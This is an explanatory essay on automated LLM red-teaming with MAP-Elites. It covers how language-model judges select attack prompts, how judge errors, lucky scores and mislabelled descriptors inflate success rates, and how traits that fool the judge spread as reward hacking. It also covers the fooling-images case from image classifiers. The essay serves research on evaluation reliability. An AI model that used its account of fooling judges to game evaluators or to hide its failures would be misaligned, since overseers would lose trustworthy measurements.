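# Language-model judges as fitness functions in diversity-seeking adversarial search

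## How the search works and what the judge decides

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out where its safeguards fail. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. According to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, testers may learn what the model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies. This work is slow and expensive, so developers now use other language models for much of it. One model writes the attacks, and another, the judge, reads the responses and decides which attacks worked.

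Some of these automated methods return a diverse collection of attacks. In those methods, the judge determines which attacks enter the collection, so attacks it wrongly accepts can end up there.

A varied collection of attacks is useful for both training and testing. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a paper on OpenAI's automated red-teamer, warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in their training data and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. They want an attacker that can vary its style even when the goal stays the same. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, note that a narrow test leaves weaknesses undiscovered. Ordinary optimisation, however, tends to reduce variety. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, write that simply prompting a model for attacks usually produces varied but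 weak ones, while reinforcement learning raises the success rate but makes the attacks very similar. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites such losses of variety as a reason to track the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate.

### Filling a grid of attacks

A quality-diversity search returns many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, and most red-teaming versions use an algorithm called MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates the algorithm with robot design, where an engineer may want to know the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight, not only the fastest overall.

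The user has to supply two functions. The fitness function f(x) returns a number for how good a candidate x is, and the descriptor function d(x) returns a label for what kind of thing it is. The possible labels form a grid called the archive. Each position in the grid is a cell, and the candidate a cell currently holds is its elite. For every cell z, the algorithm looks for the x with d(x) = z that has the highest f(x).

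In red-teaming, x is a prompt, and a common grid has risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other. Samvelyan and colleagues used ten of each, for 100 cells, and Wang and colleagues used 14 categories and 11 styles, for 154. The example below has nine cells and invented fitness values, which run from 0 (harmless response) to 1 (harmful response).

| | Role play | Misspellings | Authority manipulation |
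|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty |
| Self-harm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Violence and hate | empty | 0.6 | empty |

One round of the search then goes as follows.

1. The program picks a filled cell at random and takes its elite, say the fraud prompt in role-play style.
2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites this prompt into a new one.
3. The program sends the new prompt to the target, which is the model under attack, and collects the response.
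4. The descriptor function assigns the new prompt to a cell. Suppose it lands in self-harm by role play.
5. The judge rates the response, and the program compares the rating with that of the cell's occupant. The newcomer gets 0.8 and the occupant has 0.3.
6. The newcomer becomes the elite, and the program discards the old prompt.

The program repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the archive meets some target. Prompts compete only within their own cell, so a mediocre attack of a rare kind survives even when other cells hold much stronger ones. A prompt from one cell can still lead to a better prompt in another, since an attack that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for a different kind. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in a neural-network experiment, the lineages often passed through many distant regions of the grid.

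An empty cell accepts the first prompt that lands in it, whatever its fitness. If the new prompt had landed in the empty cell for violence by role play, it would have become the elite there whether its fitness was 0.05 or 0.8.

The scheme is still used. *EvoFlint* (2026), for example, applies it to whole conversations, keeping a small archive of strategies within each risk category and using a judge to score every turn.

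### Coverage, QD score and attack success rate

Coverage is the share of cells filled, here six of nine, or 67%. Wang and colleagues divide by the total number of cells in the grid, as in this example. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, since some combinations may be impossible, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight.

The QD score is the sum of the elites' fitness over all cells, with empty cells counting as zero. The round just described raises the QD score of the grid above from 3.1 to 3.6 and leaves coverage unchanged.

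A search can achieve high coverage even when many cells hold poor solutions. In the experiments in *Quality Diversity* (2016), simulated robots drove through a maze. The grid had 1,024 cells for different ways of driving, and the maximum QD score was 1,024,000. Most runs of MAP-Elites on the easiest maze scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three of the 20 scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs also filled every cell, but many of the cells held robots that circled inside the dead end near the start.

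Red-teaming papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR) first. This is the share of attacks that a stated evaluator counts as successful. If a fitness above 0.5 counts as success, three of the six elites in the first grid succeed, so the ASR is 50%. Dividing by all nine cells instead would give 33%.

The number of tries matters even more than the denominator. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that some studies sample one response per request, while others sample hundreds and count a success if any is harmful. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, the number used in one study they examined. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, with no attack applied. With 50 responses per request at a very random setting, they got an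 ASR of 83%. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% with one response each. The two teams used different judges, but Chouldechova and colleagues expected them to agree on most cases, so the extra tries probably explain most of the gap.

### Three forms of verdict

MAP-Elites only needs the judge to determine whether a new candidate is better than the one already in its cell. The judge can output a yes or no, a number, or a comparison of the two.

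With a yes/no verdict, fitness is either 1 or 0. This takes little compute and is easy to interpret, and Samvelyan and colleagues used it for an archive of cybersecurity prompts. But once a cell holds a prompt that received a yes, no later prompt can score higher, so the search in that cell ends even if the verdict was wrong.

A numeric score ranks attacks more finely than a yes-or-no verdict. Wang and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that labels a response "safe" or "unsafe", and take the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the fitness. Two attacks that would both get a yes can then score differently, for instance 0.81 and 0.93. Wang and colleagues treat a higher value as a more severe violation in one passage and as greater confidence that the response is unsafe in another. Confidence is the safer interpretation, since a classifier can assign a high probability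 to a minor violation. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and Samvelyan and colleagues note that once a prompt reaches it, the search can no longer identify a better one.

A pairwise judge reads the target's responses to the two prompts and picks the more harmful one, without scoring either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes that scoring answers singly may miss subtle differences between two of them, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. It also notes that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, but this hardly matters in MAP-Elites, where each new prompt is compared only with the one occupying its cell. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) cites evidence that models agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores. The order in which the judge reads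 the responses can bias it, so Samvelyan and colleagues swap the order and take a majority vote over several calls.

A pairwise comparison identifies the more harmful of two responses but doesn't measure how harmful either one is. Both may be harmless, so an archive could consist entirely of winners and still contain no working attack. A QD score or an ASR can't be computed from comparisons alone, so a search with a pairwise judge needs another evaluator to measure how well it did.

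### Rating and labelling, steering and measuring

Besides rating quality, a model in such a search can assign the descriptors. In the system of Wang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 supplies the "unsafe" probability used to rate quality and also names the risk category, which is one of the descriptors. A general-purpose model names the attack style, a small Llama model in some experiments and GPT-4.1 in others. When a model overrates a prompt that does not work, the search keeps it, which inflates the success rate. Mislabeling a prompt puts it in the wrong cell and makes the archive look more varied than it is.

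Samvelyan and colleagues have their program pick the cell first and tell the mutator to write a prompt for it. They avoid using a model to label the prompt afterwards, partly because a classifier can be inaccurate. The label therefore records what the mutator was asked to write, and someone still has to check that the prompt fits the cell.

An evaluator can steer the search by deciding which candidates survive, and it can also measure the search by producing the reported results. Chouldechova and colleagues write J₀ for the judge that helps build the attacks and J for the judge that decides whether they succeeded, and they note that the two may be the same model. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses Llama Guard 3 in both roles, since its probability is part of the training reward and also makes up the reported QD score. *Rainbow Teaming* splits the roles for its safety archive, using a Llama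 2 model to compare responses and GPT-4 and Llama Guard to measure ASR. A held-out judge has no influence on the search. GPT-4 meets that definition in *Rainbow Teaming*, but Llama Guard does not quite, because its scores helped choose which cells the search worked on.

The maze experiments show why the separation is useful. Most of those searches used the robot's straight-line distance from the goal as fitness. For the QD score, *Quality Diversity* used the shortest path the robot could drive to the goal, which no algorithm had access to during the search. A robot stuck behind a wall next to the goal does well on straight-line distance but badly on path length, so using straight-line distance for both purposes would have counted it as a near-success. Language-model judges can fail in a similar way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that an earlier form of Rainbow Teaming filled its archive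 with ineffective prompts that its evaluator had wrongly rated as effective.

A second model is not necessarily independent of the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran a jailbreaking method by Huang and colleagues, they compared using the final judge and using a separate scoring model to pick the best response to each prompt. The separate model lowered the ASR only modestly. But Huang and colleagues had trained both models in the same way, on different samples from the same distribution, so the two may well share their mistakes. The small drop therefore doesn't rule out that the final judge had inflated the result substantially.

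### Counting the judge's errors

To find out how often a judge is wrong, people have to label some of the same responses. Suppose that human raters and a judge both read 100 responses, with these invented results:

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Judge: harmless | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 36 responses that both the judge and the human raters call harmful are true positives, and the 18 that only the judge calls harmful are false positives. Precision is the share of the judge's harmful verdicts that the raters confirm, 36 of 54, or 67%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes, 42 of 60, or 70%. All three measures take the human labels as correct, as do Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *How to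 Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, who also assume that the raters have settled any disagreements.

The judge in this example reports an ASR of 54%, where the human figure is 40%. If α is the true success rate, the ASR to expect from a judge is

sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α),

which here is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. The second term is the contribution of false positives, and it grows as real successes become rarer. Lee and colleagues work through a judge with these same error rates: it overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above. Against a well-defended target the distortion is severe. If only 10 of the 100 responses were really harmful, this judge would still be expected to flag 36, and its precision would drop to 25%, although the judge itself had not changed.

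A judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two targets that both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each target, the expected ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other. Real judges' errors also vary by target. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two of their judges often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but that this rarely happened with other models.

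If we know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can calculate the true rate from the judge's rate. Lee and colleagues use a correction from 1978 that adds the specificity to the judge's rate, subtracts 1, and divides the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the table above, this gives (0.54 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40, which matches the human figure. The correction works only if the judge errs as often on the archive as it did on the responses people labelled, and a search that selects on the judge's verdicts tends to break that condition.

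## Why selecting on a judge's verdict collects its mistakes

A judge that is nearly always right can still fill an archive mostly with its errors, because most of the prompts it rates are failures. In an invented example, 200 of every 10,000 prompts the mutator writes (2%) truly succeed against the target. The judge passes 180 of these (90%), but it also wrongly passes 294 of the 9,800 failures (3%). It is right about 97% of all the prompts, yet its precision is only 38%, because only 180 of the 474 prompts it passes are true successes.

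The search tries many prompts for each cell and, when the judge answers only yes or no, keeps the first that gets a yes. A single try gets a yes with probability 0.018 + 0.0294 = 0.0474, so the probability of at least one yes in K tries is 1 − (1 − 0.0474)^K.

| Tries per cell | Cells holding a judged success | Cells holding a real success | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 38% |
| 10 | 38% | 15% | 38% |
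| 100 | 99% | 38% | 38% |

After 100 tries per cell, the search would report an ASR of 99%, but most of the attacks it counted as successes would not work. With a 2% success rate, those tries would include at least one working attack in 87% of cells, but in many of those cells a false positive would have been accepted first.

Precision stays at 38% here only because every cell is equally hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied a case where difficulty varied in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had language models attempt programming problems until a solution passed the standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to see whether it was correct. The share of wrong solutions among those that passed grew with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy problems within a few tries, which left the hard ones, where a wrong solution was more likely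 to pass the standard tests. If a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing were free.

The same thing would happen in an archive. Suppose that prompts succeed 20% of the time in half the cells and 0.2% of the time in the other half, with the same judge as before. After five tries, 41% of cells hold a judged success, and 73% of those successes are real. After 100 tries, 98% of cells hold one, but only 48% are real, because the extra tries mostly fill the hard cells with false positives.

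Quality-diversity search is especially exposed to this problem because it tries to fill every cell, including the hard ones. An ordinary search can stay with the kinds of attack that work, but MAP-Elites keeps trying even in cells for which no working attack exists. After 100 tries in such a cell, there is a 95% chance that this judge has wrongly marked at least one as a success.

### Lucky scores

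Selecting on a numeric score favors overrated prompts even when the judge is right on average. Suppose 16 prompts all have a true fitness of 0.50, and the judge's scores scatter randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the 16 scores will average about 0.68. The search keeps that prompt and records the inflated score as its fitness, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

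If the prompts differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026) show in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that when the errors are independent, the real share of the lead is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of true quality and e is the standard deviation of the errors. If s and e are equal, half the lead is due to luck.

Tests of this effect used language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores higher on a set of test questions. MAP-Elites selects the same way within a cell. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Another test ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, starting from its own best program. With 16 validation questions, the gain appeared to be 25 points on each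 of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Robotics researchers have studied this problem in quality-diversity search. A simulated robot may start each trial in a slightly different position, or its sensors may be noisy, so the same controller scores differently from one trial to the next. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, therefore treat a solution's fitness and descriptor as distributions instead of fixed values. MAP-Elites normally evaluates each solution once and never re-evaluates its elites, so it tends to keep solutions that had a lucky trial. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a hopping robot with an excellent recorded score of 2,648 that hopped a few steps and fell over when the researchers replayed it.

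Recorded fitness can also climb to unrealistic values, because once a solution with a lucky score holds a cell, only one with an even luckier score is likely to displace it (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025, *Extract-QD Framework*).

To find out how much of an archive is luck, these researchers build a corrected version of it. They evaluate each solution many more times, place it in the cell that matches its typical descriptor, and keep the best solution in each cell. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the original archive "illusory" if it holds solutions in cells where they do not belong. Flageat and Cully use 512 new evaluations per solution and report the percentage of the QD score that is lost in the corrected archive. A drop from 80 to 60 would be a loss of 25%.

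Plain MAP-Elites had the worst losses of all the methods compared. On three of the four robot tasks, it did significantly worse than a version that generated random solutions. The proposed explanation is that MAP-Elites keeps evaluating near-copies of its existing solutions until one gets a lucky score, so better optimisation made the recorded scores less trustworthy.

One remedy is to score each candidate several times before admitting it. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) found that ten evaluations per candidate significantly reduced the loss on every task. But halving the random error takes four times as many evaluations. Flageat and Cully also found that strict early testing can hold the search back by discarding unreliable solutions that might have led to good ones. Flageat and colleagues instead use a quarter of each round's evaluations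 to re-evaluate elites already in the archive. Their method matched or beat the best alternative on every benchmark task.

In red-teaming, both the judge and the target can introduce noise. A prompt that draws a harmful response once in 20 attempts can enter the archive because of that one response. The judge's verdict is correct, so rerunning the judge on the same response will not reveal that the prompt rarely works. The program has to sample the target again too.

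### Blind spots

Scoring an input again helps only if the judge's error changes from one call to the next. It does not help with a blind spot, a kind of input on which the judge errs in the same direction every time.

Suppose two judges have the error rates of the first example, but one errs at random on each call and the other always errs on the same responses. A single round of testing against human labels would give both the same sensitivity and specificity. If each judge votes three times and the majority decides, the judge with random errors wrongly passes only about 0.3% of failures and catches 97% of successes, so its precision rises from 38% to 88%. The other judge gives the same answer all three times, so its precision stays at 38%.

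One problem in the programming experiments shows a blind spot in the standard tests. It asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote one that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. The tests contained only whole numbers, so the faulty function passed and would have passed however many times they were run.

Writing style can bias language-model judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 of them on safety comparisons, measuring separately whether a judge repeats its own verdict and whether irrelevant features of the text sway it. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Juries of several models agreed better with people and were less easily swayed, but even the best jury remained sensitive to apologetic wording.

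A jury can remove only the errors its members do not share. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models on about 350 safety prompts and found that they often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input, so a jury could help somewhat. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against human labels, found requests on which almost all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong.

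Some errors fall between noise and blind spots. A judge may give the same verdict every time it scores a particular text but a different one when it scores a paraphrase. Scoring the same text again therefore makes the judge look reliable. But the mutator keeps producing variants, and each one is another chance for a wrong yes. To detect this kind of error, a tester has to reword the response without changing its meaning and see whether the verdict changes.

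### What the children inherit

In an evolutionary search, most prompts are rewrites of prompts that the judge has already accepted, rather than separate draws as assumed so far. This makes the judge's blind spots much more damaging than its noise.

If a prompt was selected because of a lucky score, its children are scored anew and will usually score lower. The parent's inflated score then makes it harder to replace, an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Their data fit this idea, although they did not isolate the cause. With 16 questions, the measured gains of changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won a selection were too high by 5.2 points on average. Their model, which assumes fresh questions each time, gave 9.7 points. Lock-in may keep out real improvements, but it also keeps out some new errors.

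A trait that fools the judge can pass from parent to child. Flageat and Cully (2020) note in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that any offspring in MAP-Elites is nearly a copy of something already in the grid. For example, a prompt might lead the target to write a menacing scene with no harmful content, and the judge might mistake the tone for harm. A rewrite that keeps the menacing scene will probably fool the judge as well. If the mutator adapts the prompt to another risk category, the trait can spread to a new cell.

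Whether the archive gets worse depends on whether real attacks or the traits that fool the judge survive mutation better. Suppose an archive of 100 cells holds 38 real successes and 62 false positives, and each elite produces one child for a different cell. Suppose also that a real attack still works in its new cell 30% of the time, and that a fooling trait still fools the judge 60% of the time. Ignoring the judge's other errors, about 11 children succeed and about 37 fool the judge. Precision among the accepted children is 23%, down from 38% in the original archive. If the two survival rates were swapped, precision would rise to 55%.

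Traits that fool the judge may survive better than real attacks. A real attack has to get past the target's safeguards again in each new risk category, where they may be stronger, whereas a fooling trait only has to reappear in the response. When a fooling trait spreads for this reason, the result is reward hacking, in which the measured score rises but the search gets no closer to what the score was meant to measure. This can happen without the mutator trying to deceive the judge, because the program keeps what the judge accepts and makes more of it.

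Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, show how a few lineages can take over. They evolved attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, from 50 starting prompts and used an OpenAI moderation model for the fitness score. Their program sorts similar prompts into groups, which they call species, instead of a grid. In one set-up, it left 70 of the top-scoring prompts ungrouped, and 34 of those were on the topic of a single starting prompt. The researchers inspected one run and found paraphrases. They had no human ratings of the responses, so the high scores could come from real attacks or from the moderation model's mistakes.

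### How an archive comes to look varied

False positives and wrong descriptors both raise coverage, and even small descriptor errors can misplace most of an archive. In 2020, Flageat and Cully added random noise to fitness and descriptors on three tasks, using grids of about 10,000 cells. Fewer than 20% of the elites that plain MAP-Elites kept were in the right cell. Red-teaming grids have far fewer and broader cells, so random noise should move fewer prompts across a boundary. But a labelling model that consistently confuses two attack styles would still put prompts in the wrong cells.

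A wrong label can also destroy variety that the search had found. In an example from Flageat and colleagues, a faulty sensor records a robot's four-legged walk as three-legged. This walk is faster than any real three-legged walk, so it takes the cell for three-legged walks and keeps the real ones out. Similarly, a strong fraud prompt that the labelling model mislabels as self-harm could displace weaker but genuine self-harm attacks.

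More accurate fitness scores do not solve this. One method in the 2020 experiments scored its elites repeatedly but left them in the cells where they were first placed, and it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Good solutions stayed in the wrong cells because, with their scores now accurate, a new solution with a lucky score could no longer replace them.

Flageat and Cully cite earlier work showing that MAP-Elites also favours solutions whose descriptors vary a lot between evaluations, because they easily spread to several cells. In red-teaming, a prompt that touches on several risks at once might spread the same way, with near-identical rewrites ending up under different labels.

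The variety a search appears to have depends on the labelling tool. Shelar and Desell grouped the same 3,139 prompts with two measures of similarity, after tuning the grouping method for each. One measure gave 167 species with 1.7% of their members off topic, while the other gave ten species with 80.6% off topic. More species did not reliably mean more variety among the best prompts. In the searches themselves, the variety of the 50 top-scoring prompts declined in every set-up.

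Errors in labels and verdicts compound. Suppose a search fills all 100 cells, giving 100% coverage, but only 80% of the labels and 70% of the verdicts are right. If the two kinds of error are independent, 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 cells hold a working attack of the labeled kind. That number would be 70 if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 50 if they never overlapped.

Even those 56 cells may contain much less variety than they seem to. If 40 of them hold the same trick applied to different crimes, a developer who fixes that one weakness will disable all 40 attacks, even if every label and verdict is correct. A grid of risk categories and attack styles can't reveal this repetition unless the style labels are specific enough to identify the trick.

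### When the argument fails

Selecting on a judge's verdict does not have to collect mistakes. If the judge in the first example wrongly passed 0.1% of failures instead of 3%, its precision would be 95%. Some checkers produce no false positives. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a program that verifies mathematical proofs. With such a checker, more tries can only help, and missing a correct answer means, at worst, making another attempt. Few kinds of harmful response can be checked that strictly.

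Precision is also high when real successes are common, as they may be against a weakly defended target. If half of all prompts worked, the original judge would have a precision of 97%.

A numeric score can help the search recover from false positives if the judge gives its highest scores mainly to real successes. Suppose 2% of prompts really succeed, and the judge gives a top score to half of these successes and to 0.1% of the failures. Then 91% of top-scoring prompts are real successes, and with enough tries top-scoring prompts will replace the weaker false positives in their cells. But if the judge gave top scores to 10% of real successes and 1% of failures, only 17% of top-scoring prompts would be real successes, and longer searches would make the archive worse. A judge's performance in a search therefore depends on the responses it rates highest, and its average accuracy is a poor guide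 to that performance.

Finally, a trait that fools the judge may not survive mutation. If the judge's error depends on an exact phrase that the mutator nearly always changes, children of a false positive will fool the judge no more often than any other prompt. The errors then stop spreading from cell to cell, but new prompts still produce false positives at the original rate.

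## Images evolved against an image classifier, 2014 to 2015

The earliest clear case of a quality-diversity archive filling with its evaluator's mistakes comes from image recognition and involves no language model. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran MAP-Elites with a neural network as the fitness function. They hoped to evolve recognisable pictures of familiar objects but mostly got abstract patterns and visual static, which the network labelled as starfish, baseballs or centipedes with near certainty. They called these fooling images.

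The network was an image classifier that gave each image x a confidence f_z(x) for every class z it knew. The archive had one cell per class, and the search looked for the image with the highest confidence for each class. It used no separate descriptor function. The program compared each new image with the elites of all the classes, so one image could take several cells at once. Because the network gave every image some confidence for every class, the first image could fill the whole archive, so coverage was uninformative.

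Nguyen and colleagues attacked two classifiers. LeNet recognises the handwritten digits 0 to 9 in the MNIST dataset and misclassified 0.94% of test images. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of a much larger dataset, ImageNet, and its top prediction was wrong 42.6% of the time.

They also stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding used a separate number for every pixel (three for colour images), and these numbers started as random noise and mutated independently. The pattern-based encoding used a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, to compute each pixel's colour from its position. A change to that network can alter many parts of the picture at once, so the images tend to have symmetry and repetition.

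| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | Pattern-based | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pattern-based | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even the weakest combination, AlexNet with the direct encoding, produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real photographs was 60.3% overall and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. The pattern-based images therefore scored about as high as correctly classified photographs, and no confidence threshold would have separated the two. Nguyen and colleagues also produced high-confidence images without evolution, using gradient ascent, which adjusts all the pixels directly to raise the confidence. These images reached 99.99% and were again mostly unrecognisable.

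### Features that set a class apart

The paper's explanation is that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything an object of that class normally has. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background but no ball, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea. Images that LeNet classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars.

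The way such a classifier computes confidence makes this easier. It turns one raw output per class into percentages that add up to 100, using a function called softmax. Suppose one class has a raw output 10 points above the other 999, which are all equal. Its confidence is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) ≈ 96%,

and it makes no difference whether the raw outputs are 15 and 5 or 5 and −5. The confidence measures the lead over the other classes, and the network has no class for "none of these".

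Nguyen and colleagues noted that these classifiers estimate p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. The region of image space a classifier labels "starfish" can be far larger than the region real starfish photographs occupy, and an image can lie deep inside it without resembling any of them. A model that also estimated p(x) could give less weight to confident labels on improbable images, but in 2014 such models did not work well enough on ImageNet to test this.

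Overall shape seemed to have little effect on the classifier's confidence. Many of the evolved images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered confidence slightly. An image of a remote control with a huge number of buttons scored higher than one with fewer, although no real remote looks like that.

The evolved images were strikingly diverse across classes. The researchers had thought evolution might produce nearly identical images for every class, since earlier work had shown that an imperceptible change to a picture can switch its label. But the features that distinguish a baseball do not distinguish a starfish, so different cells rewarded different features. Closely related classes were less varied. Within one run, three kinds of lizard ended up with similar images, and so did three kinds of toy dog. Another run found a different image type for the same lizards,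 so there were several ways to fool the network for each class.

This problem is harder to notice than an archive of near-copies would be. The images did differ from one another, so someone measuring only how different they looked would have had no reason to suspect that the labels were wrong.

### Could people recognise them?

Nguyen and colleagues described the images as unrecognisable but did not report testing whether people could name them. They noted that many images made some sense once the viewer knew the label. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with 48 of the pattern-based images. They showed 200 people each image with two labels, the classifier's and one drawn at random from the other images, and asked which the classifier had chosen. People picked the right label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

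Random labels are easy to rule out, so later versions of the experiment were harder. When people chose between the classifier's first and second choices, they favoured the first for 71% of the images. When they chose from all 48 labels, the classifier's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. People also agreed with the classifier more often than chance on eight images that looked like television static.

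Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed earlier data and ran five new experiments. They found that people and neural networks agreed much less about adversarial images than earlier work had reported, and that the level of agreement depended on the choice of images and the design of the experiment. People showed no agreement with the networks on images made by some well-known methods.

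The two sets of results can be reconciled. A person can choose "baseball" over "bagel" for a white pattern with red lines because of a slight resemblance, without thinking that the picture shows a baseball. The classifier's 99% confidence was still badly wrong, but it often erred by giving nearly conclusive weight to a feature that people could see too.

### Second networks and retraining

Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting values, then evolved images against one and tested them on the other. For ImageNet, the second network gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both networks were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. For MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. When the two networks agreed on a label, the network used in the search was nearly always more confident.

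Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and GoogLeNet agreed on 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance for 1,000 classes. Checking the labels with a second network would have caught most of these fooling images but missed about a fifth.

Including several networks in the search gave only limited protection against high-confidence fooling images. When fitness was the average confidence of three networks, two of them closely related, evolution still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations, and the median was 65.2%. A network added to the search also can no longer serve as a held-out check on the results.

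The researchers also tried to fix the classifiers by retraining them. They added a class for fooling images, put the evolved images in it, trained a new network, and then attacked the new network.

Retraining on fooling images did not stop MNIST networks from being fooled. The researchers repeated the cycle of evolving images and retraining until they had 15 networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. Median confidence in new fooling images fell to 73% and 76% for two of the retrained networks, but it was above 97% for the other twelve, including the last.

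For ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence score from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retraining used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as a normal class has, and did not prevent fooling without that imbalance. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The researchers suspected that pattern-based images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

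The researchers then gave the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures made with the same encoding but unlike any it had trained on. It put 45 of them (64%) in the new class, which suggests it had learned to detect the style, whether or not the picture showed a real object. That was a reasonable defence for a classifier of photographs, but a safety judge retrained in the same way might learn to treat role play as a sign of a false positive and start passing harmful role play.

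### People as the selectors

Those 70 pictures came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images. A visitor started from random images or from a picture someone else had published, selected favourites, received mutated offspring and repeated this until they had something worth publishing (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). In its first three years the site collected over 7,500 images. The average image took about 150 generations of selection, usually by several people in turn. "Face", "eye", "creature" and "fish" were among the most common tags.

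People used the pattern-based encoding to breed recognisable pictures on Picbreeder, so the encoding can produce them. When Nguyen and colleagues showed AlexNet some of these pictures, its top label was often related to the title the breeder had given. Neither the encoding nor a general inability to classify such pictures explains the fooling images, so the most likely cause is how the images were selected.

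Picbreeder's users and the classifier had different tasks. Users could develop an image toward whatever it resembled and abandon unpromising ones, whereas the classifier had to select a best image for each of 1,000 fixed classes, some as specific as a breed of dog. People required to choose an image for every class would also have had to keep some poor ones, though they would presumably not have given them 99% confidence scores.

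In 2015 the same three researchers presented nearly the same system as a success. They called it an Innovation Engine, which combines an evolutionary algorithm that generates variety with a neural network that recognises what is interesting. Vice's *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations* described the two parts as an "artist" and a "judge", and reported that the paper won a best-paper award. The first version again used MAP-Elites, the pattern-based encoding and confidence in the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This time the researchers emphasised the images that did resemble their class, often in a stylised way. They had already won an award for a selection of images at a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%.

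An artist needs only a few good images from the archive and can ignore the rest. Someone who reads the archive as a list of 1,000 things the system can depict needs most cells to be right. An attack archive can be used in both ways. A developer looking for a few new weaknesses can discard the duds, but an attack success rate (ASR) includes them all.

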